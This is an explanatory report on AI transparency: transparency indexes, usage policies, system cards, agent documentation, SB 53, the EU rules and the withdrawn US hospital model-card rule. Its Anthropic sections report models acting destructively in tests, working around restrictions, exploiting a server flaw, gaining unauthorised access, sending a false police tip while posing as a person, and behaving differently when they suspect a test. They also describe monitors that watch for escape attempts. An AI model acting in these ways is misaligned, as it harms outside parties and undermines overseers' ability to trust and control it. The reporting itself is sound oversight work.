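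Disclosing statistics on enforcement earns a separate point, so a company can describe its methods in full and still miss this one. Anthropic was the only company to earn all five points on usage policy. It publishes reports on misuse of its models and, under the EU's Digital Services Act, on its enforcement actions and handling of complaints. But it missed the point for its policy on keeping and deleting users' data, which OpenAI earned, because it did not make clear how a deletion request affects data used for training.

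Companies can earn some points when they have nothing to disclose. IBM earned the point for explaining how users learn that a company trains its model on data from its products. Its answer in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* begins "Not applicable", because IBM does not train its Granite models on customers' prompts. Since 2025 a company that lacks information can also earn the point by saying so and naming whoever holds it. This is fair to a company that trains its model on rented computers and does not know how much energy they used, but it makes high scores harder to interpret. Writer, which sells models to businesses, scored 100 per cent on usage data, although no company published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM had explained that they lack key information from the businesses that deploy their models.

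### The December 2025 results

| Company | Model | Score | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Researchers |
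| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Researchers |

The scores form three groups. The top three companies average 78, the next seven 36 and the last three 15.

Companies disclosed least about the make-up of their training data, where they earned 15 per cent of the available points on average. Scores were also low for usage data (25 per cent), computing power (26 per cent) and the model's impact on society (29 per cent). Ten of the 13 companies gave none of the key information on the environmental impact of building their models. Companies scored far higher on usage policies and model release, at 69 per cent each.

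Companies were also more willing to publish results that help sell a model. Twelve published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results when they released it. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

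The three top-scoring companies all sell to businesses rather than consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of a model's risks. They also suspect that the large companies in the middle want to avoid a low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index also argues that secrecy is largely a choice, since IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Its data suggest another explanation, that IBM may have less to lose by publishing its methods than a company whose advantage depends on a much larger investment. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what a model cost to build, about $10 million for IBM's and $7–8 million for Writer's. Developers were most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most computing power.

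### Did transparency fall?

The drop from 58 to 41 was soon reported as a decline across the whole industry. Members of the team announced the results in an article for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which does mention that the criteria had changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated in its opening summary that foundation model transparency had declined in 2025.

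About 11 points of the 17-point drop come from changes in which companies were included, and about 6 from lower scores at the companies that stayed. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. The five that left had averaged a little over 60, and the four that joined averaged 21.5.

Even the 6 points reflect changes in both companies' behaviour and the test, because the researchers deliberately made some indicators stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a "potentially incomplete" description of several things its model could do, even one as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically worked to improve in the later stages of training. A fair comparison would require scoring the 2024 answers against the 2025 indicators.

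All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, and Mistral's score fell by 37 points. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years lost less than two points on average, but some of their scores changed considerably. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from individual disclosures that companies made in 2024 and did not repeat.

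| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | Energy used in training | 570,000–760,000 kWh | No figure |
| OpenAI | Supplier of computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| Meta | Processors used | 16,000 Nvidia A100s | The type and total hours, but not the number |
| Mistral | Model weights | Published | Not published |

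These cases do not depend on the average or on which other companies were in the index. Most involve a new model, so the company may not have deleted anything, but users of the new model still know less about it than users knew about the old one. Mistral changed its business more than its reporting, because its flagship went from a model anyone could download to one it keeps private. Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took the matter up.

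Wan and colleagues give examples of such losses but do not count them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a separate survey of how companies and outsiders evaluate AI's effects on society, offers some support. It found that companies' own reporting on environmental impact and bias had declined over time. Some large developers did become less open, most clearly Meta and OpenAI, but the 17-point drop greatly overstates the change.

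The rise from 37 to 58 the year before needs the same caution. Companies wrote reports for the first time in 2024 and used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this change in method.

### What a score can and cannot show

A company earns points for making a statement, and the researchers do not test whether the statement is true. They accept only official company sources because, they say, outside reports might bias the results and the company may not have confirmed them. A newspaper investigation that contradicted a company's account would not lower its score. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* reports that academics and non-profits cover bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers do, but the index's rule excludes their work. The same survey found that only developers can speak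 with authority about the origin of their data, their costs and their computing facilities, so company sources are the right ones for those subjects.

Scores also rise with the effort a company puts into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports average 54, and the others 25. Wan and colleagues accept that reporting explains much of this gap, because a company can reveal things that no outsider could find, but they argue that the companies that wrote no report are also less open in general. To test this, they looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as code or model weights. Companies that wrote reports earned an average of 4.6 of these six points, and the others 3.5. This difference supports their argument, but it is much smaller than the overall gap, so reporting effort probably accounts for much of the overall gap. One exception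 is Anthropic, which wrote no report, although it commented at length on its draft scores, and still scored higher than four companies that wrote one.

IBM put the most effort into its answers, almost all of which follow the format of the researchers' own examples. This makes answers easier to compare, but it also means that a score partly reflects how well a company has learned to answer the test. A high score also has commercial value. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises IBM's score of 95 and its 23-point lead over the next company. The Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues disclose and say did not affect the results.

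Every indicator counts for one point, whatever its importance. Publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did, is worth as much as testing a model's risks before release. Companies with similar totals can also have different practices. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, but they differed on 18 indicators, ten of which only Google satisfied and eight only Amazon. The researchers publish the results by topic along with every company's full report, so readers who care mainly about usage policies can use those scores instead of the total.

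The ranking also depends on what the assessors measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in the same month and graded eight companies on safety, including how they assess risk and protect whistleblowers. Seven of them are also in the transparency index. Among those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank in the top three in both indexes, but xAI ranks last on transparency and fourth on safety. The safety index did not grade IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs.

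Companies object that some of this information should stay private. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could expose trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models. Wan and colleagues answer a related objection, that describing security measures weakens them. They believe a company can give the detail they ask for with little or no loss of security, and eight of the 13 companies, including Google, described how they guard against theft of their models. This answers the security objection well but does not settle the one about trade secrets.

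For anyone assessing a system in use, the index's biggest gap is that it covers the companies that build models but not the organizations that deploy them. None of its 100 indicators measures whether a hospital or welfare office checks a model's output. The "oversight mechanism" indicator concerns a body that reviews the model before release, not the people who supervise the model in use. The closest indicator awards a point for giving other developers guidance on responsible use, but it does not measure whether anyone follows that guidance.

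People affected by a model also get little attention. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) reported that no developer disclosed much about how users could seek redress for harm. The original indicators on usage policy covered whether a company justified its enforcement decisions and allowed appeals. In 2025 the researchers replaced these with indicators on how often companies enforce their rules and how the rules vary between regions.

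The index seems to affect what some companies publish. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models from theft, and 11 of them had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of the disclosures they later found on this subject. They see it as a way to change companies' behaviour as well as measure it. The scores don't show whether customers or regulators act on the new information.

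### A review of impacts rather than disclosures

In April 2026, the non-profit Partnership on AI published a different kind of assessment, the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which looks only at what happens after a model is released. It covers four practices: sharing information on how people use models, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the reviewers divided these practices into 19 activities and read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports.

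The review covers 13 providers, nine of which are also in the 2025 index. The other four include Microsoft and Cohere, which declined to take part in the index, and Stability AI, which did not respond to the researchers. The review does not cover xAI or Midjourney, the index's lowest scorers.

The reviewers rate the progress of "practice leaders" and "the rest of the field" as limited, moderate or significant, instead of giving points. The leaders made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on everything else. The rest made limited progress on reporting incidents and moderate progress on research and feedback. For usage information, their rating is "limited" in one place on the report's web page and "moderate" in another. These broad ratings are harder to check than yes-or-no scores, and they measure improvement rather than the level a company has reached. Partnership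 on AI's *Annual Report 2025* describes the organisation as a community that includes industry, so the organisation is not fully independent of the companies it reviews.

The main gap is the same in both assessments. Partnership on AI's review found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, providers report child sexual abuse material, but the extent of other misuse remains unknown. The review also found that providers put more effort into collecting feedback on security risks than on broader safety concerns.

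Neither assessment covers what companies tell governments in private. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. A company's public score could therefore fall even as regulators learn more about its models.

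## System cards and usage policies of the large AI developers

Unlike the provider of a welfare tool, the provider of a general-purpose model cannot state the model's intended use in one sentence. People use the same model to write software, plan holidays and ask about chest pains, and other companies build products on it that the provider may never see. Large developers therefore write less about what a model is for than about what customers may not do with it, and they set out these limits in a usage policy.

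A usage policy is a weak substitute for a statement of intended use. It lists what the developer prohibits and permits everything else, including tasks the model does badly. Accuracy figures also lose much of their meaning when the developer has not named a use.

### Medical and legal advice

Usage policies commonly include a rule on advice that normally requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contains at least the company's third wording of this rule.

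| Version | What customers may not do | What would make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Provide tailored legal, medical or financial advice | A qualified professional reviews it, and the customer discloses the use of AI |
| October 2025 | Provide tailored advice that requires a licence | A licensed professional has "appropriate involvement" |
| November 2026 | Build or offer AI tools that give other people such advice | The same |

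The October 2025 wording caused confusion because, read literally, it ruled out a use that OpenAI was promoting. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a place to bring health questions when it launched GPT-5, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. Many users now thought the chatbot would refuse such questions. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients that the tools would work as before and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability.

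The 2026 wording removes most of that contradiction, since a person asking about their own rash is not building a tool for others. But it treats similar products differently, because the rules apply to OpenAI's customers and not to OpenAI. ChatGPT can discuss the rash with no doctor involved, while a start-up selling a skin-advice chatbot built on the same model needs a licensed professional.

The start-up may also struggle to work out what it must do. In *API usage policy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the maker of an AI "longevity doctor" app asked whether a professional had to review its chat messages. The oldest of the three rules, which applied at the time, used the word "review". "Appropriate involvement" is less specific and could mean that a doctor reads every answer or that one approved the design once. OpenAI's changelog for the 2026 version does not mention licensed advice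 by name, so a developer who reads only the changelog may miss the new wording.

Other developers take a similar approach. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as one way OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shift liability to users. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, argues in the article that people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is not their lawyer or doctor. That is a fair expectation of users who have read the terms, but less fair for those who have seen only the advertising.

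OpenAI also forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The rule covers decisions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services, in fields such as medicine, employment, credit and government services. If the welfare office had run its tool on an OpenAI model, its second-year arrangement would have broken this rule. But OpenAI does not define human review, so a caseworker who approved hundreds of suspensions an hour might satisfy the wording. OpenAI can also exempt some partners from its policies, so an outsider who sees a forbidden use can't always tell whether the customer has permission.

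Users may not know when a developer is restricting them. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 limited help with developing frontier language models, the most capable kind, without notifying users. After criticism, Anthropic apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the software.

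### One system card and the four questions

A system card covers much more than a usage policy does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, covers safety tests before release, how the models handle violations of the usage policy, and the risks of letting them write code or operate a computer. It also includes an alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model is pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

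In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned the organisations that received the model through Project Glasswing against deploying it unmonitored, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the card. This makes human oversight part of the intended use, but the warning is adequate only for a deployer who already knows what to monitor and how.

Some of the system card's tests cover the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can edit files and run commands. A software team learns more from these tests than from tests of the model alone. But a customer who connects the model to payment software or patient records creates a new system that the card cannot cover.

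In the Claude Code tests, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18 to 25 per cent of the time, against 40 to 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators had written the beginning of the model's response, which can steer a model towards bad behaviour, so these rates are not estimates of how often ordinary users would lose files. Anthropic's monitoring software detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses, but a rate just below that would still mean almost 100 attempts per million responses. Either result alone could lead a reader to misjudge the risk badly.

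Outsiders can't easily check whether such figures are true of the model in use. Monitoring software counts only what it detects, and a model may behave differently when it appears to recognise a test. In a passage quoted by Willison from the 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results for three extreme scenarios. The model had often written that it might be in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. Withholding an unreliable figure is better than publishing it without a warning, but readers still don't know how the model would behave.

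Anthropic partly automates its internal supervision of models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The alert prompts a person to step in, but its value depends on how many alerts that person receives and what they do about them.

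Effect is the hardest thing to assess from a system card, because the card does not show whether organisations follow the advice to monitor Mythos Preview.

### Agents without documents of their own

Many people now use these models through agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or filling in forms with little human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 items of information on each of 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Nearly all run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, often under another company's brand. A customer may therefore find a system card for the model but none for the agent.

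| What the developer has made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Results of capability tests | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The four agents with their own cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although Staufer and colleagues count only two in another passage. Staufer and colleagues argue that a card for the underlying model isn't enough, because an agent's safety also depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies.

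Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were blank. Claude Code had information for all eight of its entries, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it for one. Agents sold to businesses had the largest share of blanks, at 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat products.

The gaps extend to human oversight. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to intervene once a task had started. Four agents that act on their own had no documented way to stop them. IBM had the highest score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index for its Granite model, but its watsonx was one of these four, so a company can evidently document a model thoroughly and still leave out basic information about a product.

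Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so a blank entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing. Business customers may also receive documents that the public cannot see. But the researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, and only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments.

Sometimes no single company has enough information to document an AI system completely. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses assemble their own agents from templates. Breeze requires human approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of these agents. The model comes from OpenAI, and HubSpot's customers cannot inspect it. A full account of who supervises such an agent would need information from HubSpot, the customer and OpenAI.

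### What the law now requires

California has made part of this documentation compulsory through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

A developer that releases a new frontier model, or substantially modifies an existing one, must publish a transparency report. The report must include the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions or conditions on use, and a way to contact the developer (Goodwin, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to ZwillGen.

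SB 53 does not specify how detailed the description of intended uses must be. A developer could probably comply with a short list such as writing, coding and research, which would not help a hospital decide whether to use the model to prioritise patients. The law also applies only to companies that develop frontier models. A company that builds an agent on another company's model does not have to report on the agent, so the law does not address most of the documentation gap shown in the agent index.

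The EU puts more emphasis on disclosure to regulators and business customers. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on their models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that providers can use for both purposes. The form has entries for the acceptable use policy, the intended uses and the kinds of system a model can become part of. Under "intended uses", a provider can describe the uses it restricts instead of the uses it intends, as developers were already doing.

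Providers give some of the form's entries to companies that build on the model and others only to authorities that ask for them. The code encourages publication but does not require it, whereas Californian reports are public (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The EU duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's rules for high-risk systems are separate and more demanding.

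### What emerges after release

Developers write system cards and transparency reports when they release a model, so they have to report problems that emerge later in another kind of document. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, is part of an effort to report on models' behaviour more often. The company also publishes system cards with each new model and risk reports every three to six months.

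The October report covers cases in which Claude took unintended actions on outside websites during tests or internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

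One case became public through the police: on 18 July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, posing as a person who might have information. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 8 October. *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) gives the date of notification as 7 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam and nobody acted on it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

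Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine or ten to tell the police. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by more than two months, while faster notification would have shortened it by little more than a week. The tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), and the model's system card was about nine months old at the time.

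Incident reports can be incomplete too. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of test runs, but it missed some.

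In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that the original account had overlooked. Staff found the missing transcripts in August because they were preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. They then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

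Disclosure also accompanied some changes in practice. IANS reports that Anthropic restricted some types of internet access during testing. This is better evidence that disclosure affects practice than most model cards offer, though the incidents themselves may have prompted the change.

SB 53 would not necessarily have made Anthropic report the false tip any sooner. The law requires developers to notify California's Office of Emergency Services of qualifying incidents within 15 days, according to Fisher Phillips. But it focuses on catastrophic risk, and a false tip that a spam filter catches probably does not qualify.

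### How much detail to publish

Anthropic left the affected organisations' names out of its October report and gave less detail about each case, because the organisations had asked it to and because identifying them could expose weaknesses in their systems. California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk but lets them remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

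Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should begin with the people who will read a disclosure and the decisions they have to make. They borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information matters if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published draft recommendations on corporate disclosure and is a client of Allison-Hope.

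Developers need to think more about their readers. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026) draws on a survey of 400 end users, developers and policymakers. Only 32 per cent of the end users had ever opened a model card. When asked what they most needed from transparency, 73 per cent of all respondents chose being able to trust a system's accuracy. Google funded the work, but the findings are not favourable to the companies that write the cards.

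Different readers of the October report need different details. The operator of an affected website needs a full account quickly and in private. A company that uses Claude needs to know what permissions the model had and which restrictions it got around, so the company can check its own settings, but it has little use for the website's name. A researcher who doubts that the impact was minimal needs to see the transcripts, and could read them under a confidentiality agreement. Security is therefore a good reason to withhold names from the public, but a poor reason to withhold the general conditions in which the model misbehaved.

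Protecting trade secrets is an even weaker reason for many of the gaps in these documents. A developer might lose an advantage by describing its training data or computing power, but it would lose almost nothing by explaining what "appropriate involvement" of a doctor means or how to stop an agent.

A weakness of Allison-Hope and Wallace's approach is that the company decides who its main readers are. The Philadelphia police were not Anthropic's customers, investors or regulators, so Anthropic would have had little reason to list them as readers of a report on Claude. A fixed list of required items, like the one in SB 53, depends less on the developer's guess about who will need the information.

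## The US rule on documenting predictive tools in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast pulse are common among hospital patients and easy to misread. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, added a sepsis model to its software. The model scores each patient's risk and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outside researchers had published a large test of it.

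Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers to document predictive tools for the hospitals that use them. The government will withdraw the requirement on 28 December 2026, partly because it doubts that anyone read the documents.

### The Epic sepsis alert

The original model recalculated a patient's score every 15 minutes from the health record. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and told customers that it had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

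*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. An external validation tests a model on patients from outside the places that supplied its training data. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. Excluding scores calculated after sepsis began, the researchers found an AUC of 0.63.

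They also calculated how the alert would have performed at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. It would have gone off in 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total, and sepsis developed in 843 of those. It would have missed the other 1,709 cases, two-thirds of all sepsis cases in the hospital. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had promptly treated most of the patients it correctly flagged, so it would have offered new help in only 183 cases.

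Epic replied that the study was hypothetical and ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the alert. It also said that hospital administrators could see the model's full formula. That made the model fairly transparent, but a hospital cannot learn from a formula how many cases an alert will miss on its wards.

How well a sepsis prediction model works depends partly on the hospital's patients. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital's patients can also change quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43 per cent in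 the first weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients.

The original model's accuracy also depended on what staff did, because it used orders for antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so part of the model's apparent accuracy came from the people it was supposed to warn. Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured this effect at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they counted scores from a patient's whole stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture, the test a doctor requests on suspecting a serious infection.

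A weak score can still help in a well-designed process. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent Epic's alert to both a pharmacist and the treating staff. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours on average, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial had only 598 patients. It also tested the alert together with the pharmacist's help, so it does not show that the alert alone would have worked.

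All these figures describe an older version of the product. Epic released a new one in 2022, as Ross reported for the health news site STAT in *Epic Overhauls Popular Sepsis Algorithm Criticized for Faulty Alarms*. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. The last change fits the main lesson of the Michigan study, that accuracy at one hospital is poor evidence of accuracy at another.

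### What the rule required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but some federal programmes require or encourage it, and more than 96 per cent of hospitals use certified software, according to *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz. In its HTI-1 rule, released in December 2023, ONC (2024) added requirements for "decision support interventions", meaning software that helps staff make decisions about patients.

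The rule treated a tool as predictive if it had learned relationships from training data and used them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024) gives sepsis risk as an example and says that large language models would probably count too if the developer of certified software supplied them for use in decisions. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that the developer did not have to document a tool that a hospital built itself or bought elsewhere, even if the tool's output reached staff through the certified software. The same screen could therefore show two sepsis alerts, only one of which the developer had to document.

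A developer had to provide 31 pieces of information, which the rule calls source attributes, for each predictive tool it supplied. ONC and its critics both call the result a model card. The last column of the table below fills in the attributes for Epic's original alert as an illustration. It is not Epic's own card, because the company had replaced that version before the rule applied.

| Group | Attributes | What the developer had to state | Original sepsis alert |
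|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built and funded the tool; what it produces | Epic; a score that predicts sepsis |
| Intended use | 4 | The purpose, patients, users and role in the decision | Prompts staff to check hospital patients for sepsis, but leaves the decision to them |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | Uses and settings to avoid; known risks and limits | Do not treat a low score as evidence that a patient is free of sepsis |
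| Data and fairness | 6 | Who was in the training data; which personal characteristics the model uses; steps taken against bias | About 405,000 encounters at three health systems, 2013–2015 |
| Validity | 9 | Results on the developer's own data and elsewhere; who ran the outside tests; effects on patients' health | AUC of 0.76–0.83 according to Epic and 0.63 at Michigan |
| Maintenance | 6 | How often the developer checks and updates the tool; results on local data | The hospital's own results, with a date for the next check |

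A hospital that saw both figures in the validity row would have had good reason to test the alert before switching it on. But the rule allowed developers to mark some attributes as unavailable, including outside tests and results on local data. A card for the alert in 2019 could have met the requirements with Epic's own figures and no outside test. A careful buyer could still have taken the statement that no outside test was available as a warning.

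The attributes also failed to cover the sepsis model's most revealing flaw, its use of antibiotic orders as an input. Developers had to say whether a model used characteristics such as race, sex, language or age, but they did not have to list its other inputs, so they could complete the whole card without mentioning antibiotic orders. ONC had designed this part of the card to expose bias, and it was less suited to exposing a model that relied on the decisions of the doctors it was meant to help.

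The software had to show the cards to a limited set of users at each hospital, who could also add and revise entries, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. The cards were not public, and the rule gave patients no right to see them.

Developers also had to analyse the risks of their predictive tools, such as poor validity and reliability, take steps to reduce them, and set policies for the data they used. They had to publish a summary of this work publicly online and review it every year. HIMSS notes that ONC could demand the detailed records for any tool. Certification established that the software could display a card, but ONC did not check whether the performance figures on it were accurate.

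Before the rule, hospitals got less information about predictive tools. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared the documents for 12 Epic models with 15 published guidelines on what such documents should contain. The documents for the median model covered 39 per cent of the items that applied to it.

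### How the rule ended

Developers had until 31 December 2024 to meet the requirement. Less than a year later, on 29 December 2025, ONC proposed to remove it. ONC released the final version of that proposal, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. Most of HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's report to Congress on the rule.

HTI-5 removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises another seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The decision support criterion is one of the seven revised, and it remains without the model card. The deleted parts include the display of source attributes, the risk-management requirement, and the duty to keep both up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

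In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC presents the whole package as a way to remove "burdensome and unnecessary requirements". It expects developers to spend the time they save on what hospitals need, and new companies to enter the market because certification will be easier. According to Nonalgorithmic's essay on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's reasons for dropping the cards were that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that the burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal non-discrimination rule.

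The proposed rule explained that HTI-1 had cited two Biden administration executive orders, on racial equity and on AI, and that President Trump had revoked both in January 2025. Developers had also complained to ONC that they had to support predictive tools using any item in a national data standard, even unlikely ones such as the type of a patient's phone number (ONC, 2025). This complaint was reasonable, but ONC could have addressed it by shortening the list of data items, and it has little to do with whether a hospital should know how a sepsis model performs.

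### What the cards cost

HHS estimates the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion. According to Pennic, this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year in perpetuity from 2027, discounted at 7 per cent. The estimate covers every change in the rule, not just the one to model cards.

Healthcare Dive reported estimated savings of $1.53 billion for the proposed rule. That was slightly less than the estimate for the later version, even though the proposal would have removed 34 criteria instead of 14. ONC may have changed its method, or the 20 criteria it decided to keep may cost developers very little. Either way, the totals don't show the cost of any single requirement. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025) estimated that the average developer would save 4,000 hours in the first year, but that figure also covers all the proposals together.

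Developers had already paid for much of the work. AMIA's *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026), from an association of more than 6,000 specialists in health information, points out that they had built the displays and written the cards by the end of 2024. The remaining cost was keeping the information current. The rule was meant for developers that do not monitor their models properly, and those that do would bear most of this cost anyway.

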